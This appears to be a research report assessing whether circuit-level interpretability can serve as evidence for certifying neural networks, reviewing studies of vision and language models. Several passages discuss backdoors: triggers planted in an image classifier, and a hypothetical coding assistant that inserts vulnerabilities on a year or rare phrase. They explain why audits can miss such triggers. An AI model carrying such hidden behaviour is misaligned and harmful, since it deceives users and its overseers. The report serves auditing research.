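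*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared this network with InceptionV1 on drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The artificial neurons approximated InceptionV1's across the range. Few explanations of neural networks have passed a test this demanding. Someone who had misunderstood the algorithm would be unlikely to build a working copy of it. The copy was incomplete, however, because InceptionV1's neurons detect curves in images with varied colours and textures, and the artificial ones were not robust to such variation. InceptionV1 has additional machinery to handle it, and a detector that has to work in rain and at dusk would depend on that machinery.

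The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They say they spent those months on detail, and that a visualisation and a set of photographs had shown them the basics at first glance. That is encouraging for someone who wants a rough map of a network, but a certifier also has to worry about unusual inputs on which a neuron does something else. Even after months of work, the researchers could conclude only that any second function of the curve detectors must be rare.

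### The dog and car circuits

Other circuits in InceptionV1 involve whole objects. One has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The pathways run in parallel through three layers, inhibiting each other, and their outputs then meet in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah reports that removing a neuron for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. A tester who knew only the overall error rate would have no particular reason to count left-facing and right-facing animals separately.

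The car detector combines parts according to their position. It looks for windows at the top of the area it sees and wheels at the bottom. A simplified version with invented weights shows how someone could read this from a network:

car = max(0, windows at top + wheels at bottom − windows at bottom − wheels at top).

An ordinary car, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, scores 2. An overturned car, with the two reversed, scores −2, so the neuron does not activate. The analyst has found a likely failure without using a photograph of an overturned car.

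The circuit becomes much harder to follow in the next layer, where InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Olah and colleagues suggest that this superposition saves neurons, and that the network can still tell cars from dogs later as long as the two do not appear together. Cars and dogs do appear together on streets, so a tester could reasonably try the network on photographs that contain both.

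Mixed neurons also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Ablating a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars will disturb the recognition of cars, even if the analyst only wants to study dogs.

By Olah's count in slides from 2020, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. The team treated the first five layers as early vision. These contain 1,056 neurons, so the team understood about 845 of them. It understood about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000 or so, which is about 24%. Coverage was therefore lowest in the layers that recognise objects, which a certifier most needs to understand. These figures count neurons, not the connections between them. Olah wrote in the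 same slides that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

If a visualisation explains a neuron, it should help people predict the neuron's response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw up to nine reference images that strongly activated a neuron, usually with others that activated it least. The reference images were either visualisations or ordinary photographs. Participants then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the neuron more strongly.

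In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%. If we assume they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with visualisations and 84% with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. When these participants saw only one reference image, they chose correctly 65% of the time with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. Those who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. Borowski and colleagues had also used the first experiment to check whether published examples are unusually clear. Participants scored only slightly better on neurons selected for their clarity than on randomly selected ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Visualisations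 thus carry information about a neuron, but less than the photographs that the researchers used as a baseline.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with nine models to test whether newer and larger models were easier to read. They might have been, because with more neurons they might need less superposition, and their decisions had become more like those of people. The largest model had 89 million weights. Some models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each model, 30 people judged each of 84 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

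People given photographs as references chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither model size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, and the newest designs scored slightly below InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old.

These results come from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph activated the neuron more than almost any other in the collection and the second photograph activated it less. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Scores dropped sharply, and were close to chance when people were given visualisations. The neurons that people found easiest in the first version were not necessarily easy in this harder one.

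A pedestrian detector usually works in this middle range of activation. Its miss rate depends on half-lit or half-hidden pedestrians, who activate its neurons moderately, and the study found that people are poor at predicting moderate activations. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that checking every neuron in InceptionV1 alone would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Does the network process visualisations like photographs?

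A visualisation might activate a neuron by a different route from the one that photographs take through the network. In that case it would tell an analyst little about how the network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this in an ordinary, unmodified InceptionV1. They used the neurons of the last layer, because each of these stands for a known category. For a category such as cats, they compared the activations in every earlier layer for three kinds of pair:

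- two photographs of cats, with similarity *S*(same)
- a photograph of a cat and a photograph of something else, with similarity *S*(different)
- a photograph of a cat and the visualisation of the cat neuron, with similarity *S*(visual).

They then calculated a score:

(*S*(visual) − *S*(different)) / (*S*(same) − *S*(different)).

A score of 1 means the network processes the visualisation as it would another photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means the visualisation resembles cats no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

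Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its colours and textures. But the scores stayed low in later layers that, according to earlier work, respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence.

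They also caution that, mathematically, knowing where a function reaches its maximum gives very little information about its values elsewhere. Suppose two neurons reach their highest activation, 10, on the same image of a standing person. On an image of a crouching person, one reaches 9 and the other 0. Their visualisations could be identical, but only the first neuron would help detect someone tying a shoelace in the road.

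This experiment does not refute the account of the curve detectors, because it tested visualisations of neurons in the last layer, and curve detectors are close to the input. Visualisation was also only one of seven arguments for that account. The drawn curves, the weights and the hand-built copy would still support it without any visualisations.

### Planted triggers

A certifier wants to find faults, and predicting activations helps with that only indirectly. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested directly how well tools find faults. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by tampering with its training, so that it gave images containing a trigger a wrong label the researchers had chosen. Some triggers were small patches, some were changes to the style of the whole image, and some were ordinary objects. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could score the tools' answers.

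The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a decision. They gave these tools images that already contained the trigger, which is far more help than a real inspector could expect, but the tools still often failed to highlight it. The researchers then tried seven methods that generate images from the network alone, including forms of feature visualisation. People looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from a list of options. Some methods helped, but none revealed all the triggers reliably.

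The trial is a fair reason to be cautious about using such tools to search for unknown faults. It is weaker evidence about circuits, because no participant traced how a trigger led to the wrong label.

### The reply that neurons were the wrong unit

Defenders of circuit analysis can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that it concerns single neurons. *Zoom In* had already defined features as directions and acknowledged that some neurons respond to a mixture of features. If a network spreads "leg" over 20 neurons, people will struggle to describe any one of them, however clear the feature is. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes one feature per neuron. They add that people scored well above chance, so the assumption cannot be entirely wrong, though features could still be arranged in other ways.

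Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, with dictionaries of two to eight times as many features as each layer had neurons. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features. Gorton also found more curve detectors, at orientations that the ten neurons in 3b had covered poorly. This supports the defenders, because better tools made more of the network readable. But curve detectors were the most thoroughly studied family of neurons in the best-known vision model, and the known set had been incomplete for four years without anyone being able to list what was missing.

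Researchers have since moved to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Zimmermann and colleagues had left visualisations of these models out of their study because there was no generally accepted method for producing them. In 2025, Joseph and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the vision transformer in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Only about 10–15% of neurons and features could steer the model's output precisely. There were still thousands more steerable features than steerable neurons, because the autoencoders had many more features than there were neurons.

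Researchers have also used circuits to repair a real fault in CLIP. If someone tapes a note reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP may label the picture an iPod. In 2025, Hufe and colleagues traced this error to attention heads in the later layers that pass on information about written text. Ablating those heads made CLIP much harder to mislead with text, reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1%, and required no retraining.

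Advocates of circuits promise results like this one, but the circumstances were favourable. Testers had discovered the fault years earlier, so the analysts knew what to look for, and an image classifier can largely do without the ability to read text. The evidence that the repair worked also came from behavioural tests. Such tests are necessary because a repair may be incomplete. In Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma network, removing neurons linked to plasters and reddened skin left much of the network's fault in place.

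### What a certifier would gain

Suppose that analysts find a circuit in the pedestrian detector that combines features for a head, a torso and legs. With invented weights, its final step might be

score = 2 × head + 1 × torso + 2 × legs − 2.5,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the detector reports a person if the score is above zero.

| Pedestrian | Head | Torso | Legs | Score | Detected? |
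|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Legs behind a parked car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| Head and torso behind an umbrella | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | No |
| Bent over a pushchair, head hidden, legs behind it | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | No |

The certifier now has specific situations to test. Umbrellas may not have been on anyone's list of test conditions, and the circuit explains why they matter. It also suggests that the model detects wheelchair users by a narrow margin, because their legs may not look like a standing person's.

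Estimating a miss rate from the circuit would still require measuring how often pedestrians carry umbrellas and how reliably the head feature responds at 50 metres in the dark.

The parts of the network outside the circuit can also change the answer. Olah and colleagues note that the curve detectors receive many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. If the pedestrian circuit left out 100 such connections, and each subtracted 0.01 from the score, together they would lower it by 1. That is twice the margin by which the detector finds the person behind the parked car, so the car would not brake, even though the analyst's diagram showed the main mechanism correctly.

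## How reliable is a circuit as evidence?

A certifier usually receives a circuit diagram with a score, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit. Even when both are accurate, they can be weaker evidence than they seem, because another circuit might fit just as well, a different ablation might give a different score, or the circuit might fail on the few inputs that matter.

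### Several circuits can fit the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for a circuit single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, a logical function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including these two:

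(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both methods always give the right answer when intact, but they fail on different inputs when a step breaks. If the step "A AND B" is stuck at 0, the first method fails when both inputs are 1. If the step "A AND NOT B" is stuck at 0, the second method fails when A is 1 and B is 0. Predicting what an edit to the network will do therefore requires knowing which method the network uses.

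The researchers first enumerated every circuit in the network and ran each by itself. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for logical steps that matched the activations of its neurons, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in total. Even a single neuron can have more than one interpretation. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the analyst counts values above 0.5 as "true", but AND if the threshold is 1.5.

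They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so even this demanding intervention test did not show which algorithm the network used.

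The problem grew with the size of the network. In the search that started from circuits, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

To test whether this happens beyond toy networks, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task in a language model. In a simplified example, suppose four components add 4, 3, 3 and 2 to the score for the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total exceeds 5. The first and last components add up to 6, and so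 do the middle two, so either pair reproduces the model's answer even though the pairs share no components.

Experiments on real models also suggest that circuits may not be unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of this in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that an analyst might report as circuits in language models from three families, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is somewhat reassuring for clear cases, but a certifier often cares most about doubtful ones, such as a half-hidden pedestrian.

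### The score depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices analysts make when measuring faithfulness, such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and what to replace the ablated activations with. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by ablating heads. Ablating connections instead, at the word positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

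A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

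Miller and colleagues do not conclude that the scores are worthless. Different ablations test different things. Setting activations to zero removes everything a component contributes, so the circuit must include the components that determine that a name should come next. Replacing activations with an average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select between the names. Both tests are reasonable, but a certifier has to know which one the analyst used. Scores from several defensible methods would also help, since a claim that holds under only one of them is fragile.

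*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) takes this further by varying seven analytic choices together and tracing their effects on the statement a company would file with a regulator. Even with only two options per choice, there would be 128 possible analyses. According to the paper, circuit-level evidence is not robust to this variation.

### Published circuits under stricter tests

Another way to judge a circuit is to decide in advance what an ideal one would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

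- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about equally often. The researchers allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should bear no relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

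The tests covered six circuits. Two came from programs that researchers had compiled into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. These included the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code, and the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases such as "from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

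| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that partially passed the tests came from very small transformers, while the two that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, which is still tiny by current standards.

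These failures count less against the circuits than they seem to, because the tests are strict. A circuit that scored 1% below the full model on every input would lose every comparison and fail the equivalence test. All four circuits did much better than chance on looser tests. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, for example, were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The passes also need careful interpretation, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the test detects no departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

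The minimality failures meant that the researchers could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, and a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' own minimality test, which was more favourable, examined heads instead of connections and allowed for duplicates.

A circuit can also be real but give little information about the task in question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits from five language models and checked two further properties. A consistent circuit uses mostly the same parts from one example of a task to the next, and a specific circuit differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of large components were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of circuits made of individual neurons. If an analyst reports that certain heads carry out the coding assistant's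 planted fault, a certifier should therefore ask whether the same heads are also in the circuit for writing ordinary code.

### Other components can compensate

Ablation can mislead if other components change their behaviour in response, as the backup name movers did in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused the model to develop these backups.

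Dropout cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a language model trained without dropout. A later attention layer then affected the output substantially more than it did in the intact model, which partly made up for the loss.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, gives a simple way to measure self-repair. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, so an analyst who looked only at the drop would underestimate the head's direct contribution by 60%.

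Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before each component receives them, so removing one contribution enlarges those that remain. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the compensation to this rescaling and part to neurons that normally erase some of a head's output, and erase less when that output is missing.

A small drop can also occur when no other component has compensated for the ablated one. If a head adds 5 to the right answer's logit and triggers another component that subtracts 2, ablating the head removes both effects. The logit then falls by 3 instead of 5, as if another component had made up the difference. Something similar happens in the indirect-object circuit, where the heads that push against the right answer weaken when the name movers are ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines how much apparent self-repair depends on how strongly an ablation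 disturbs the model. Setting a component to zero and setting it to its average value can disturb the model by quite different amounts.

The difference matters when removing a dangerous behaviour, because a real backup can restore the behaviour after its main circuit is gone, while a counterweight that has only become less active cannot. The usual remedy is to search again after the first ablation for components that have become more important. An analyst who disables the year feature in the coding assistant should repeat the whole search on the edited model, then test that model with prompts dated 2024.

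### Good averages can hide rare inputs

Suppose the coding assistant handles a million requests, and 1,000 of them contain an unusual phrase that makes it insert a vulnerability. An analyst finds a circuit for writing secure code that predicts the assistant's behaviour correctly on the other 99.9% of requests but wrongly on all 1,000 dangerous ones.

Checking the circuit on a random sample may not expose the problem. The chance that a sample of 100 requests contains none of the dangerous ones is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 1,000 requests it is still 37%, and the analyst would need about 3,000 to bring it down to 5%. Even if the sample included one dangerous request, the score would only drop from 100% to about 99.9%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. And if the analyst writes the prompts from a few templates, as researchers usually do, the unusual phrase may never appear.

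Checking whether a circuit agrees with its model is a behavioural test, so the zero-failure bound applies to it. The circuit would support a stronger conclusion only with a further argument about untested inputs, such as a mathematical guarantee.

The average scores of published circuits hide variation between prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored the indirect-object circuit one prompt at a time, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. The extreme values arise partly because the formula divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which can be close to zero. If the model's is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit scores 30,000%. But the spread in the middle half shows that the circuit fails to match the model on many individual prompts, even though it matches on average. Miller and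 colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over examples can also merge different mechanisms. When a model handles some examples in one way and some in another, the standard methods can combine both into a single circuit with a high score. Circuits from different versions of the same task sometimes shared few connections, and a circuit from one version could match the model poorly on another. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process alike, then finding a circuit for each group.

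That would help with the coding assistant if the dangerous requests were in the data, since they might form their own group. An analyst can also run the circuit and the model on a large sample of real requests and inspect those where their outputs differ most. Neither method finds a trigger that is missing from the data, which is one reason it is hard to prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

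### Errors in replacement models

Circuits built from features add another possible source of error, because the features belong to a sparse autoencoder or transcoder that only approximates the original network. Researchers normally test this approximation on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff examined the worst case when someone rewords the text.

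They studied five families of open models, with between 124 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and paraphrased the text before it in three ways. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a medium one replaced all the content words, and for a major one a language model rewrote the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features for the original with the 20 most active after a change, using the Jaccard index:

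features in both lists / features in either list.

If the two lists have 10 features in common, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. If they are identical, it is 1. These are the results, averaged over layers:

| Model | Tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
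| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap for major paraphrases fell to 0.05, which means about two features in common out of 20.

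For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the range of each of the model's activations across the paraphrases. These ranges form a box, and the figures are for the point with the least overlap that an algorithm found in it. The box contains many points that no paraphrase produces. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), for instance, the box also contains (1, 1). The real paraphrases may therefore share far more features with the original than the table shows.

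The same applies to the paper's most striking example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features concerned biology. In the example, "someone" is changed to "somebody" and all four disappear, but the paper does not show that the reworded sentence has this effect. The features disappear at a point that the algorithm found by suppressing them.

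The second part of the study measures the mismatch between the replacement and the original. Ladner and Althoff look for the smallest number *δ* such that, everywhere in the box,

|original output − replacement output| ≤ *δ*

for every number in the output. Suppose the original computes 2*x*, the replacement computes 1.8*x*, and *x* lies between 0 and 5. The difference is 0.2*x*, which is never more than 1, so *δ* = 1 holds for every input in the range, including those that nobody tried. Real networks are too complicated for an exact answer. The researchers searched for bad cases to show that *δ* must be at least a certain size, and used verification software to prove that it can't exceed a certain larger size.

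For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff could certify a typical *δ* below 1, which is about as much as rewording changes the model's own activations. Results at later layers were so much worse that they think meaningful interpretation is ruled out there. Transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders, as expected, because transcoders have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input. The software checks one layer at a time and can't yet handle a whole model.

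Fine-tuning GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the errors possible anywhere in the box reduced the certified bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes the result easier to read. However, the copy of the original sentence became slightly worse, and in a separate test with very small changes to the activations, the retrained autoencoder had a median bound of about 30, compared with 11 for the original autoencoder. Even after the 90% reduction, the median bound was about 50, although a typical box extended only 0.7 in each direction. The actual errors may be much smaller, but nobody has proved this.

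Retraining improved the overlap much less. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain everywhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model itself, because GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a model computes something different after a rewording, a faithful replacement should show different features, so low overlap doesn't prove that the replacement is wrong. A complete change of features would be harder to explain this way in the other 79% of cases, where the prediction stayed the same, but the published overlaps do not separate the two groups. The certified mismatch is stronger evidence because it compares the replacement with the original on the same activations.

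Users of attribution graphs partly avoid this problem because they test their conclusions in the original network. The results they confirm there for a prompt do not depend on how well the replacement model would handle a paraphrase. An auditor who relied on a list of active features to block dangerous requests would not have this protection.

### Networks with known circuits

Analysts can calibrate their methods on networks whose circuits they know, such as the compiled programs that Shi and colleagues used. But compiled weights differ from those of trained networks, so the benchmark InterpBench uses new transformers trained to keep the compiled circuit with weights that resemble ordinary ones.

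In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 25 such cases to predict which connections belong to a circuit, and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for another method that they fitted to each case separately.

A method with scores like these can still make many errors. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, of which 20 form the circuit, and a method finds 85% of those 20 while wrongly including 10% of the rest. The reported circuit would contain 17 correct connections and 98 wrong ones.

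Even when a circuit is known in advance, which connections count as part of it can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore falls outside the circuit if ablation means replacing its activation with one from another input, which changes nothing, but inside it if ablation means setting the activation to zero, which destroys the information. An earlier comparison of three search algorithms had used the circuit defined by zeroing as the right answer, although the algorithms replaced activations with those from other inputs, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit defined by replacement instead and had every algorithm evaluate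 single connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for ordinary trained transformers. Shared benchmarks such as MIB (Mueller et al., 2025) let researchers compare methods under the same conditions, but when the true circuit is unknown, these comparisons have to rely on measures such as faithfulness, which have the sensitivity already described.

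Researchers can also test a circuit's predictions on held-out interventions and inputs, which doesn't require a known circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* found poor transfer between versions of a task using this kind of check. Such tests can rule out many rival explanations, but the XOR network shows that several may remain.

### Can several explanations all be useful?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does.

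This reply works only if the rival circuits agree on what the certifier needs to know. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites research in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, but the circuits in its own experiments were not functionally interchangeable. A certifier could therefore ask for the conclusions that all adequate circuits support. Suppose an analyst finds ten circuits for the coding assistant's fault. If all ten start from the year in the prompt but only six use a particular head, the analyst has better evidence that the fault depends on the year than that this head carries the signal.

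In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it. They alter parts of each model that don't affect the task, producing variants that should use the same algorithm as the original. If the two models also share an algorithm, each model's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. The comparison gives a score from 0 to 1.

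They tested this on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. On the indirect-object task, models from the same family scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, while GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other.

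This could let an analyst study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one, which would save a lot of work. But Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had published to decide which parts of the language models they could safely alter. If one of those circuits left out something important, the comparison could also be wrong.

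## Can knowledge of a mechanism prove something about behaviour?

Checking a circuit on a sample of inputs, like any other test, cannot guarantee anything about inputs outside the sample. Advocates of circuit analysis hope that knowing how a network works could support such a guarantee.

People already use knowledge of how ordinary programs work to prove things about their behaviour. For example, a program can find the largest of four numbers by keeping the larger of the first two, comparing it with the third and keeping the larger, and then doing the same with the fourth. A short argument based on these steps proves that the program is right for every possible input. If analysts could recover a similar algorithm from a network's weights, they might be able to prove something about the network in the same way.

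### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check every one, and the networks' average accuracy over all of them was 99.92%.

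The head first attends more to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the numbers are 50, 49, 20 and 10, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. If the other three numbers are all 49, the 50 still gets 53%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

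A proof here consists of a calculation and a mathematical argument. The calculation uses a network's weights to produce a figure, such as 95%. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, this figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation serves as the length of the proof.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of how it works. The next proof uses the way the design combines attention and copying. For the input 10, 30, 50, 20, if the network is right on the related inputs made up only of 50, 20 and 10, and on those made up only of 50, 20 and 30, it must also be right on the original. Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. This proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of symbols. Sub-cubic proofs are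 shorter still. They also use the finding that the network attends more to larger numbers, so they can treat all numbers well below the maximum alike and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one of its refinements | 2 million | 34.9% |

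The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, but its guarantee is weaker. It cannot rule out errors on about 790,000 inputs, while the average network is wrong on about 13,000.

Ordinary testing works better than the proof if the goal is only to estimate accuracy. A few thousand random inputs would support a claim of over 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, and a network that handled longer lists would not need more. The proof avoids the risk of an unlucky sample and identifies the inputs it covers. But a certifier worried about rare failures would need a bound much closer to 100% than the proof's 95.3%.

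### Why unexplained parts weaken a proof

To measure faithfulness, an analyst usually replaces the unexplained parts of a network with average values. To prove something about the network's behaviour, the analyst must instead assume that those parts take whatever values do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

The worst cases of different parts of a network may never occur together. Suppose one part adds 5 to the right answer's score on input A and subtracts 4 on input B, while another part does the reverse. The total is +1 on both inputs. A proof that saves time by considering the parts separately has to assume −4 from each, or −8 in total, so it cannot show that the network is right on either input. The refinement missing from the last row of the table reduces this kind of underestimate.

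Small errors also build up. If a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors of 0.1 each, with random signs, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 if it cannot rule out that the errors all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they tried to shorten the part of the proof that deals with attention. A single pattern, "attend to larger numbers", described the head's attention very well and was about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. But when the researchers simplified each underlying weight matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

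They suspect that this will often happen in larger networks, because there may be no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, even an analyst who understands everything important about a network may be unable to prove much about it. They suggest that future work could avoid this problem by replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

Their results do support a link between understanding and proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs that relied on the single attention pattern, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. An explanation that fits only a convenient sample of prompts cannot score well on this test.

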